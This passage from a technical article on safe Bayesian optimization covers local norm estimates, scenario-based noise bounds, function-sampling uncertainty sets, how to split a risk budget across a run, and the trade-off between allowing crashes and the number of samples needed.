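The paper also estimates a separate norm in small cubes around each sample. The norm of q on part of its domain is never larger than its norm on the whole domain, and the steepest parts often lie in unsafe areas that the experimenter will not enter. The smaller norms allow faster exploration, and the computer can use a finer grid in each cube. In simulated control tasks with up to eight settings, the algorithm stayed safe and improved the controllers. SafeOpt with a small guessed norm often took unsafe samples, and with a large guessed norm, it mostly explored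 little or stopped early. The algorithm also took only safe samples in 30 trials on a real Furuta pendulum.

### Simulating the noise

Radar and network delays can produce large errors more often than the usual noise assumption allows, and the noise may also depend on the setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* assumes instead that the experimenter can simulate the noise. Before each measurement, the computer draws many noise values and uses the largest as its limit. To be 99.9% confident that every limit in the run has at most a 10% chance of being too low, it needs 71 draws for the first measurement and 158 for the hundredth.

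The limits then enter the multiplier:

√β_n = B + √(λ_n/η) · √(ē₁² + … + ē_n²),

where ē_i is the noise limit for sample i, η is the noise variance used in the model and λ_n is a number below 1 calculated from the kernel. The norm bound B is still there, so this method solves only the noise problem.

In one test, the noise was heavy-tailed and grew with the setting. The new method stayed safe, while the standard method took an unsafe sample. However, the standard method was run with an assumed noise level of 0.00001, while the true noise at a setting of 0.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.11, roughly 10,000 times as much. The test therefore shows the danger of assuming a badly wrong noise level, but provides little evidence about the effect of heavy tails. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation.

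### Simulating the function itself

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* uses neither B nor L. The engineer specifies how to generate random functions from fixed building blocks with random weights. The computer adjusts each random function to fit the measurements, up to simulated noise. At every grid point, the lowest and highest values among these functions become l_n and u_n. The building blocks can include jumps, which neither a Lipschitz constant nor a common kernel allows.

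The classical theory for this construction requires more random functions as the grid gets finer. With 1,000 grid points, the paper's example needed 21,338. Only 41 of these functions touched the lower or upper bound anywhere, so removing any of the others would not have changed the bounds. With a newer theorem that uses this count, the computer draws some functions, counts how many determine the bounds, and draws a larger set if the theorem requires it. This reduced the final set to 674 functions, with 1,877 drawn in total. Using fewer functions also tightened the bounds over most of the range, because each additional function can only widen them.

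Instead of relying on B and L, the engineer has to assume that q is a random draw from the recipe after its adjustment to the data. The paper notes that this adjustment generally differs from the textbook way of updating a probability distribution, so using it is a further modelling choice. The guarantee holds on average over all functions the recipe might produce, so it cannot exclude a case like the one in Fiedler's tests of SafeOpt, where the average rate was 4% but the rate on the worst function was 29%.

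The guarantee also applies to each experiment separately. At the paper's setting of 90%, the theorem allows an average of two unsafe experiments in 20. The method took 20 samples on a real Furuta pendulum without a violation, but if the trials were independent, this is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 14%. An engineer who wants to limit the risk of any violation to 10% over the whole run of 20 could allow each experiment a 0.5% risk, but would need roughly 20 times as many random functions.

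### Setting a budget for failures

Accepting more risk by raising δ saves few samples, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. In the single-sample example with B = 1, the newer theorem certifies a distance of 0.11 length scales for δ = 0.001, 0.13 for δ = 0.01 and 0.17 for δ = 0.1, so accepting 100 times the risk increases the distance by only about half.

The risk budget for a whole run also has to be divided among its steps. Equal shares work if the number of samples is known in advance. For a run of unknown length, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* gives step t a share of 6/(π²t²) of the total probability it allows for a wrong noise bound. The first step gets 61% and the tenth gets 0.6%, and the shares never add up to more than 100%, however long the run lasts.

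Actual failures are acceptable in some experiments. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* points out that if a robot can fall without damage, a fall only wastes a trial. It recommends methods that accept a small number of crashes in such cases, because bolder exploration can lead to a better controller.

Allowing more crashes can reduce the number of samples needed. In the earlier example, the experimenter searches for a safe point within 0.01 of a single edge between 0 and 2, and each sample reveals only whether a point is safe. With one crash allowed, the experimenter has to advance in steps of 0.01 until it happens. With two, they can start with steps of 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 and so on, then return to the last safe point after the first crash and continue in steps of 0.01.

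| Crashes allowed | Samples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 199 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5 or more | 8 |

Allowing a second crash saves 179 samples, allowing a third saves 9 more, and allowing more than five saves none. The safe method on the line got equally close to the edge at 1.2 with 17 samples and no crashes, because it could measure the safety margin exactly and had a valid slope limit, L = 2. In that example, knowing the margin and a slope limit saved more samples than being allowed to crash twice.
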